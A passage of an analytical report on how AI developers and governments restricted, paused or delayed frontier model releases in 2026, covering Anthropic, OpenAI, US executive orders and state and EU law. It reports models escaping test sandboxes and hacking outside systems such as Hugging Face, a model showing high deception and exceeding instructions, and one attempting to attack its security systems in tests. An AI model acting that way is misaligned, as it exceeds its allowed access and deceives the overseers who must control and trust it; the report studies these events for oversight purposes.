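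A rival that keeps its model on its own servers can still refuse dangerous requests, but a model of the same ability with published weights would end defenders' head start completely. According to Epoch AI, the start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This suggests that finding flaws was never as exclusive as the launch implied, but it does not show that open-weight models had caught up where Mythos Preview stood out, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding one in a large program, and neither requires writing an exploit. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027.

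### Publicity, computing power and sales

Anthropic certainly benefited from the attention. It told every large company that it had a model too powerful to sell, at a time when nobody outside could check most of the evidence. Garrity, too, wondered whether the project was mainly a marketing campaign. Graham answered that Anthropic had to speak publicly because the security industry needed to prepare for such models. The tests by Epoch AI and the British institute support him insofar as they show that the ability was real, but they don't rule out that Anthropic also wanted the publicity.

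Scarce computing power would also explain a small release, though not why Anthropic limited members to defensive work. A company short of capacity might charge more and admit fewer customers, and Mythos Preview's price was high. Fable 5 cost two-fifths as much, at $10 and $50 per million tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!*. The system card attributes the decision "largely" to the model's security skills, so there may have been another reason. But a high price is weak evidence of a shortage, and a company desperate for capacity would be unlikely to give away $100 million worth of use.

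There was also a commercial case for selling only to large firms. AIChief argues that selective release helps developers set their business products apart and makes distillation harder. Distillation means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, and competitors can do it only if they have access to the better model. Fable 5 is some evidence for this explanation, because it also diverted requests that looked like distillation attempts, which are unrelated to hacking. However, Anthropic said from the start that it eventually wanted to offer such models widely, and it did so after nine weeks.

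The restriction's cost to Anthropic is uncertain. The company went without general sales of its best model for nine weeks, and the credits were worth up to $100 million at its prices, though the computing behind them cost much less. But Graham told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, so some of the lost sales might not have happened anyway.

Anthropic decided to limit the release after its own tests had revealed the ability it was worried about, and it gave the same explanation in its technical report, system card and interviews. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, the misuse it feared was still hypothetical.

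The case counts as restricted release, the fourth level of response, and the security threat best explains it. The strongest evidence is that Anthropic kept restricting access after the publicity had peaked. When it sold Fable 5 to the public, it still diverted security questions and vetted people who wanted full access, even though this annoyed legitimate customers and sent some of their work to a weaker model.

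## Paused training and postponed models, July to December 2026

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to control what outsiders did with it. In July 2026, however, models from more than one developer broke into real companies' systems during tests, without any outsider asking them to. Over the next five months, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training and postponed releases.

### The July incidents

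While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models escaped from their sandbox, a sealed test environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). eWEEK's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not catch the intrusion when it happened.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own that month. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic's models were deliberately running without their normal cyber safeguards for the tests. In one case, an outside company's test environment gave a model internet access by mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test that deliberately allowed internet access.

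In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system. Meta, too, blamed an independent testing company's mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) includes Google among the companies whose models escaped from tests that summer.

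These were unauthorised actions rather than misuse, although people had made them easier by removing safeguards or leaving a connection open. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it had been using on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If that is right, the incident had more to do with how OpenAI ran its research than with the models it was selling, which helps explain why much of the response concerned training.

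### Astra, from warning to release

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber ability in its safety framework, and announced this the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent, including during training. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes to another unreleased model.

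OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the break-in, it had stopped research jobs in which its best models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, and then restarted them one by one. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

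OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, on hold until 28 August. It restarted the run after setting new requirements for the safety and security of its training environment.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In separate expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

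OpenAI nevertheless judged its safeguards good enough for release. On its test of attempts to trick a model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had filters and account monitoring to catch some of the requests Astra didn't refuse. But a failure rate of 8.5% is still high for a model with this rating, because an attacker can keep trying.

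OpenAI released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI planned to give the strongest cyber functions first to a small group of testers, then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic had made a similar division between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI warned ordinary users that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

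### What OpenAI's framework required

OpenAI slowed Astra in keeping with its rule of halting development at the Critical level until it had worked out further safeguards. It set stricter conditions and stopped only the work that failed to meet them. This is a reasonable way to apply the rule, but outsiders could not check which work passed.

Other steps went beyond the framework. OpenAI dates the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in, and the pause covered its latest models, not only the one that might be Critical. OpenAI also began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools on models at Sol's level or above. It had rated Sol only High, so the framework did not require safeguards during Sol's development. In its August announcement, OpenAI said its new approach "builds on and extends beyond" the framework.

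OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being watched. If the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That may be true of the safeguards, some of which it had probably been planning, but the statement is hard to apply to the pause, because OpenAI itself linked the pause to the incident two weeks later. The ability tests better explain the delay to Astra, because OpenAI announced the slowdown within a day of concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level.

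### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI confirmed this the same day. The decision came four weeks after the Critical rating, but OpenAI attributed it to the model's behavior rather than the threat from hackers. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond what people asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

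Jain objected to how the model behaved, whereas the August warning had been about what Astra could do. OpenAI could withhold Astra's hacking skills from most customers and still sell them the rest of the model. It could not separate out a tendency to deceive in the same way, because that might appear in any task for any customer.

Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one that most reliably behaved as intended. OpenAI had deliberately given models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not meet OpenAI's standard. Gangwar reports that OpenAI expected it to be much better at working without human help, so the model may have become more independent and behaved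 worse at the same time, though OpenAI has not said so publicly.

OpenAI chose not to release the model, the highest level of response, and its stated reason is credible. It confirmed the decision only after a newspaper had revealed it, so publicity is a weaker explanation than it was for GPT-2 or Mythos Preview. A commercial motive is harder to rule out, because few businesses would want to pay for an agent that misleads them and exceeds its instructions, and another incident after the one at Hugging Face would have been very damaging.

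### Anthropic's summer pauses

When OpenAI disclosed its pause in August, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary, but by 1 September it had disclosed several pauses. After the July incidents, it had stopped outside companies' cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It had also suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed, but some remained on hold until staff could review it or improve the monitoring.

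The two accounts are technically consistent, because Anthropic had argued that advancing abilities gave no immediate reason to pause, and these pauses followed incidents. But they leave a misleading impression, since Anthropic was defending its decision not to pause when it had already paused some work or was about to.

Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime, and each reassigned team had to meet security goals before returning. Anthropic therefore went without features it could have sold, although it did not announce the postponement of any particular model. The July incidents almost certainly caused these pauses. Anthropic gave them as the reason, and the pauses affected the kinds of testing and training in which a model might break out again.

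### Amodei's essays and three separate delays

In September, Dario Amodei made a broader case for slowing down in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and the White House's accord with the industry that month encouraged others to do something similar. By late November, Anthropic had evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture inside the company, according to Johnson.

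The second essay, on 30 November, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and would limit how far AI could speed up its own development. Amodei considered two ways of slowing the most advanced work: capping the computing power companies use for AI research, or blocking a model until its safeguards match its abilities. He preferred the second, Johnson reports, because it would encourage companies to build safer technology.

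Amodei also described three decisions Anthropic had already made. The best known was to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic moved the start for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The company would wait longer if progress by January was not good enough.

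Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", the filters that detect harmful requests. It had limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

News reports tended to merge these decisions. Johnson, for example, applied the six weeks to a model's public release, but they apply to pretraining. Only the pause in general releases is a release decision in the ordinary sense. Delaying pretraining postpones a model that does not exist yet, and Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not affect the models customers were already using. The limit on internal use protects against a danger that remains even when a model is withheld from customers.

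Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and that it had no credible concern that an incident had occurred. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described rumours from that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were exaggerated, so they are a poor explanation for a delay to training that should have begun in November.

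### How costly the delays were

OpenAI declared Astra ready for release 25 days after its first warning. It had never announced a launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how late the model was. The company released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, later in September. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, by the middle of November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Fable 5.2 ranked first on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks at its release, and GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it a week later.

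Neither company had therefore lost its place at the frontier, but the delays still had consequences. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it gave up a finished model that it had expected to sell for at least part of the autumn. The effect of Anthropic's pretraining delay will not be visible until 2027, when the next model would have come out. The effect of its pause in general releases is harder to judge, because when Amodei described it, he did not say which models were held back or for how long.

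Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic's nearest rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would cut its lead by about half. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so on that measure a six-week delay would give up as much progress as a twelve-week delay at the old pace.

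These sums assume that Anthropic loses everything it would have gained in those weeks, which is unlikely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage about the delay on the forum LessWrong, where a reader called Archimedes raised this objection. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and might now be using the same computing power for their later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. The pause would then be part of the normal cycle.

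Other readers thought a fake pause unlikely. One argued that it would throw away Anthropic's reputation for very little gain, and another that an insider would expose it. The embedded evaluators are a somewhat better safeguard than reputation or whistleblowers, since they could notice if pretraining went ahead. But none of this answers Archimedes's point, because Anthropic could keep its word completely and still lose little.

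Staff transfers are more convincing evidence of sacrifice. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These people are hard to replace and would otherwise be making the next model more capable.

Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise may have had other causes, including the rumours about encryption, but it still weakens the claim that Anthropic accepted a large commercial loss, because shareholders would normally sell if they expected one.

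Some of the measures also serve Anthropic's business directly. Better protection for model weights keeps out competitors as well as foreign spies, and better misuse filters reduce the risk of lawsuits. The timing was also convenient. A new Congress would take office in January after an election in which many voters had turned against AI, and a company that has visibly slowed down is in a stronger position to influence the rules Congress writes.

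Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. It also reported Amodei's answer to the broader suspicion that large companies seek regulation to keep out small ones. He said that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading developers and help smaller competitors, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training. This is a good reply to the suspicion about small firms, but it does not address whether such rules would help Anthropic against rivals of its own size.

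### Whether the pauses were long enough

Some critics thought Anthropic had slowed down too little. Amodei suggested that a law might require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself would try waiting only 14 days. A short trial is defensible when no rival is waiting at all, but two weeks may be too little time to find a fault that a model shows only rarely.

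A LessWrong commenter called RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic's refusal to go further and stop alone. If things had about an 80% chance of going right with Anthropic in the lead and a 60% chance with someone else, Anthropic would make the world less safe by stopping and giving up the lead. The figures are invented, but they show that the argument depends on a large difference in safety between Anthropic and its rivals.

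Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic's standards are close to good enough and objects that Anthropic induces others to race by racing ahead itself. If it does, both of RogerDearnaley's figures would fall as the competition became faster, and the loss from stopping might be smaller than he assumes. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks it also gives Anthropic more power to raise other companies' standards. He says that when recruits explain to companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, those companies soon take an interest in the same practices.

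The pauses of August and September show companies influencing each other. OpenAI disclosed its pause first, and Anthropic disclosed its own within two weeks. Anthropic's pauses followed the July incidents, so OpenAI probably influenced Anthropic's decision to disclose them more than its decision to pause.

### Tests, incidents and objections from staff

The table gives a judgement of what prompted each decision, based on the companies' stated reasons and the timing.

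| Decision | Tests of the model or its safeguards | Incidents | Objections from staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's delay of Astra | Main cause | Added urgency | No public sign |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Added urgency | Main cause | No public sign |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Main cause | May have raised the standard | No public sign |
| Anthropic's summer pauses | No public sign | Main cause | No public sign |
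| Anthropic's pause in general releases | Main cause | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's limit on internal use | Probably contributed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Unclear | Not the cause, according to Amodei | May have contributed |

Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day of its stock market debut. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer.

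The protest probably came too late to cause the delay, because pretraining was due to start that same month. The departures more plausibly influenced it, since many people join Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and the company could expect more of them to leave. But Amodei did not mention the departures as a reason. Anthropic had also announced in November that it had met its own threshold for AI speeding up AI research, which gave it another reason to want better security before training a stronger model.

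None of the companies gave a diffuse harm, such as misinformation or lost jobs, as a reason for any of these decisions. Public anger about AI may have made a slowdown more attractive politically, but that link is much weaker than the one between a failed test and the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Google, Meta, xAI and the idea of pacing

Google, Meta and xAI are not known to have announced a pause in training comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's, although models from Google and Meta had also escaped from tests. Meta's account of its incident may partly explain this. If the fault lay in an outside company's set-up, Meta could correct the set-up and carry on training. But Anthropic paused even though its incidents also included a mistake in an outside company's set-up.

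The other three may have acted without announcing it. Anthropic disclosed its summer pauses only after most of the training had resumed, and a company that did not want to discuss an incident could have taken similar steps without telling anyone. Outsiders could not credit such a company with restraint, because they would not know about it.

By August the leading developers were using the word "pacing" instead of "pausing", and Axios reported that they had jointly signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety and is quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares pausing to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not fitting the car with a rocket engine, at least until someone can turn the engine off. A company can therefore support pacing while continuing to train and release models. Signing the letter is a statement, the second level of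 response.

The two companies that paused also rejected a general halt. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". But they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

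Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, already doubted in June that such appeals were sincere. Anthropic had just suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, and he told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The delays since then are evidence against the strongest version of that view. But OpenAI and Anthropic still intend to build more powerful models, and Anthropic plans to begin pretraining its next one in January if it is satisfied with its progress on safety.

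## What governments acted on, 2023 to 2026

Governments have been writing rules for AI models since 2023, and officials can use a few of those rules to delay a release. But no government ordered the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the second half of 2026. The table sorts the main rules by the harm that triggers them.

| Rule | Harm that triggers it | Power to delay or block a release |
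|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | None; developers had to report test results |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Cyberattacks | None on paper; up to 30 days' early access for the government |
| US export-control directive, June 2026 | Cyberattacks | Yes; it took two models offline |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, unauthorised actions | None |
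| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Catastrophes | None directly |
| EU duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Yes |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Harm to safety and rights, such as biased hiring | Yes, but postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| China's rules for public AI services | Banned political content, discrimination, copying, false information | Yes |

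### From Biden's order to the abandoned signing

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered both kinds of harm, but its requirements for developers mainly concerned security. Developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, which was more than any known model had used, had to tell the government how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. On discrimination, job losses and faked images, the order mostly told federal agencies to study the problem or write guidance. No developer is known to have delayed a model because of the order, which President Trump revoked on the first day of his second term, in January 2025.

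Trump's administration was therefore unlikely to start reviewing models before release, but it began to consider doing so after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives about the model, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. By early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) was describing the White House as a future "gatekeeper" for the most powerful models.

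The White House invited technology executives to the signing of an executive order on AI on 21 May, then cancelled the signing. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on America's lead over China.

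The abandoned draft already made the scheme voluntary and ruled out licensing, but it let the government have a model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with other partners. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June that cut the period to 30 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with securing the shorter period and with keeping the scheme voluntary when some officials wanted to make it compulsory.

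The cut mattered because developers now release models so often. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 about two months after it released GPT-5.5, so a 90-day review could have lasted longer than the gap between them. A short review can leave evaluators too little time, though. The policy institute IAPS broadly welcomed the order, but in its collection of comments, *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O’Brien), the researcher Theo Bearman points out that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

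### How the voluntary scheme works

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set a score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.

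If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" to receive it next. Elsewhere, the order encourages access for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Because the 30 days come before this limited release, not the public one, the public could wait longer than a month. The arrangement resembles Project Glasswing, but with the government getting access first.

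The order decides whether a model is "covered" only by its cyber ability. Bearman wanted the test to include biological and other weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research. His colleague Joe O'Brien wanted it to include models that companies keep for their own use. The order doesn't mention misinformation or jobs, and neither did Bearman or O'Brien.

The NSA director helps set the threshold and also decides which models have crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this prevents outsiders from catching mistakes, and proposes that research centres already working for the Defense Department check the assessments. It also recommends publishing the criteria for trusted partners, because access to the best models is valuable and the order does not explain who qualifies.

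### The June directive and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. This showed that the department could take a model off the market without a licensing scheme. The directive was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce often uses such letters for computer chips bound for China. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter came after an American company warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

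The legal basis was new in two ways. Commerce had not previously treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

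Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set by law and based on technical facts. It complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. On 26 June, Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls four days later, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

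The government cited a security threat, but it may have had other reasons. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over military uses of Claude. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that nobody had explained why Commerce had acted against Anthropic alone, which led some to suspect the government was targeting the company.

OpenAI's case weakens that suspicion a little. The company had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but the administration asked it to limit the release. On 26 June, OpenAI gave the model only to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else. Quartz (2026) reported that about 20 partners had access until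 9 July, when OpenAI began a general release with the administration's approval. In the meantime, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions.

GPT-5.6 is a clear case of the fourth level of response, in which a government delays a release, although this delay lasted only 13 days. The model's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity had drawn officials' attention. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Fear of the same treatment can't explain all of its cooperation, though. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to a source, OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the directive.

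### Did federal policy change?

CSIS thought the June order changed very little. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's centre test their models for security risks before release, so the order mainly extended an existing practice to more agencies. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) compares the scheme to the voluntary promises about testing that leading developers made to Biden's White House in 2023.

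The opposite view is that the government now licenses models without admitting it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that the directive, the approval of GPT-5.6 and an unpublished framework together do. The center is a liberal think tank, but some free-market writers agree with it. On the day of the signing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wrote of the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'".

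These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they judge different things. CSIS judged the text of the order, which did not bind any developer. The ban on compulsory licensing was a smaller concession than it appeared because, as Just Security explains, the president could not lawfully have created such a scheme unless an existing or new law authorized it. The Center for American Progress judged what officials did in the following weeks, mostly with export controls that they could have used without any order. The directive changed policy in June 2026 far more than the order did.

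It is hard to tell how much officials have used this influence since then. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration finished the detailed framework in early August but decided not to publish it. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) found it unclear which partners would get early access and whether any foreign government would qualify. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot know whether the framework has delayed other models.

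Secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party a new model before an election and refusing it to the other. Sam Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was discussing possible part-ownership by the government, which reviews the company's releases. There is no evidence that officials have favoured anyone in this way, but the public could not reliably find out if they had.

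### The accord of 29 September

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

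The accord names cyber, biological and chemical risks, but not deepfakes, misinformation or effects on jobs. It commits companies to ensuring that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That clause was almost certainly a response to the summer's break-ins, since three signatories had disclosed such incidents.

The companies took on no legal duties under the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). An outside audit could lead a company to postpone a model, but the accord does not require companies to wait for an audit before release. For now, the accord belongs at the second level of response, statements and research.

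### California, New York and Illinois

American states have gone further than the federal government in writing binding rules, but for an even narrower set of harms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only catastrophes that meet its thresholds for deaths or damage in a single incident. The model must also have contributed by giving expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping its developer's or user's control, or by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

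Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does not let California officials stop a release. But it gives the state indirect influence by requiring companies to follow their published frameworks, so a company that promises to halt at a certain threshold and then continues breaks the law. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the group thought its framework required. OpenAI disagreed with that reading of the framework. A company can also avoid a violation by rewriting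 its framework first, provided it publishes the change and its reasons, and a $1 million fine is small compared with the sales of a leading model.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law close to one California had already enacted. From January 2027, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would also have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage.

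Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is a similar law aimed at catastrophic risks. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An audit is stronger evidence than a company's own report, but it checks whether the company followed its procedures and does not require approval before a release.

These three laws do not cover bias, misinformation, lost jobs or copying. States address some of those harms elsewhere, usually through rules about products. California's training data law, AB 2013, is a partial exception because it links a concern about copying to release. It requires developers to post a summary of their training data before they make a generative AI system available, but they can comply by publishing a web page.

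### Europe's systemic risks and postponed duties

The European Union has the broadest rules, and its officials can block a model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Developers that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

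A developer that signs the code promises to release a model only if it judges these risks acceptable. The European Commission can demand information, test a model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this published legal basis with the American scheme, whose criteria are secret. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026 and is not known to have used them to stop a model.

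Manipulation is the only one of the four that resembles a diffuse harm. An early draft of the code also listed large-scale discrimination, but the final version left it out of the risks developers must always assess. Even in Europe, the rules for the most powerful models therefore focus on mostly the same dangers as the companies' frameworks.

The EU addresses discrimination mainly through separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, a supplier must show that it meets standards for data quality, accuracy and human oversight, so these duties can delay or block a product over a diffuse harm. Most were due to begin in August 2026, but shortly before then the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

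The Commission justified the delay mainly by saying that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. This was true, but businesses had also lobbied for relief, and the EU did not postpone the duties on systemic risk. The same amendments banned nudification apps, so European legislators acted quickly on a social harm with identifiable victims and a public scandal while postponing the rules against less visible ones such as biased hiring.

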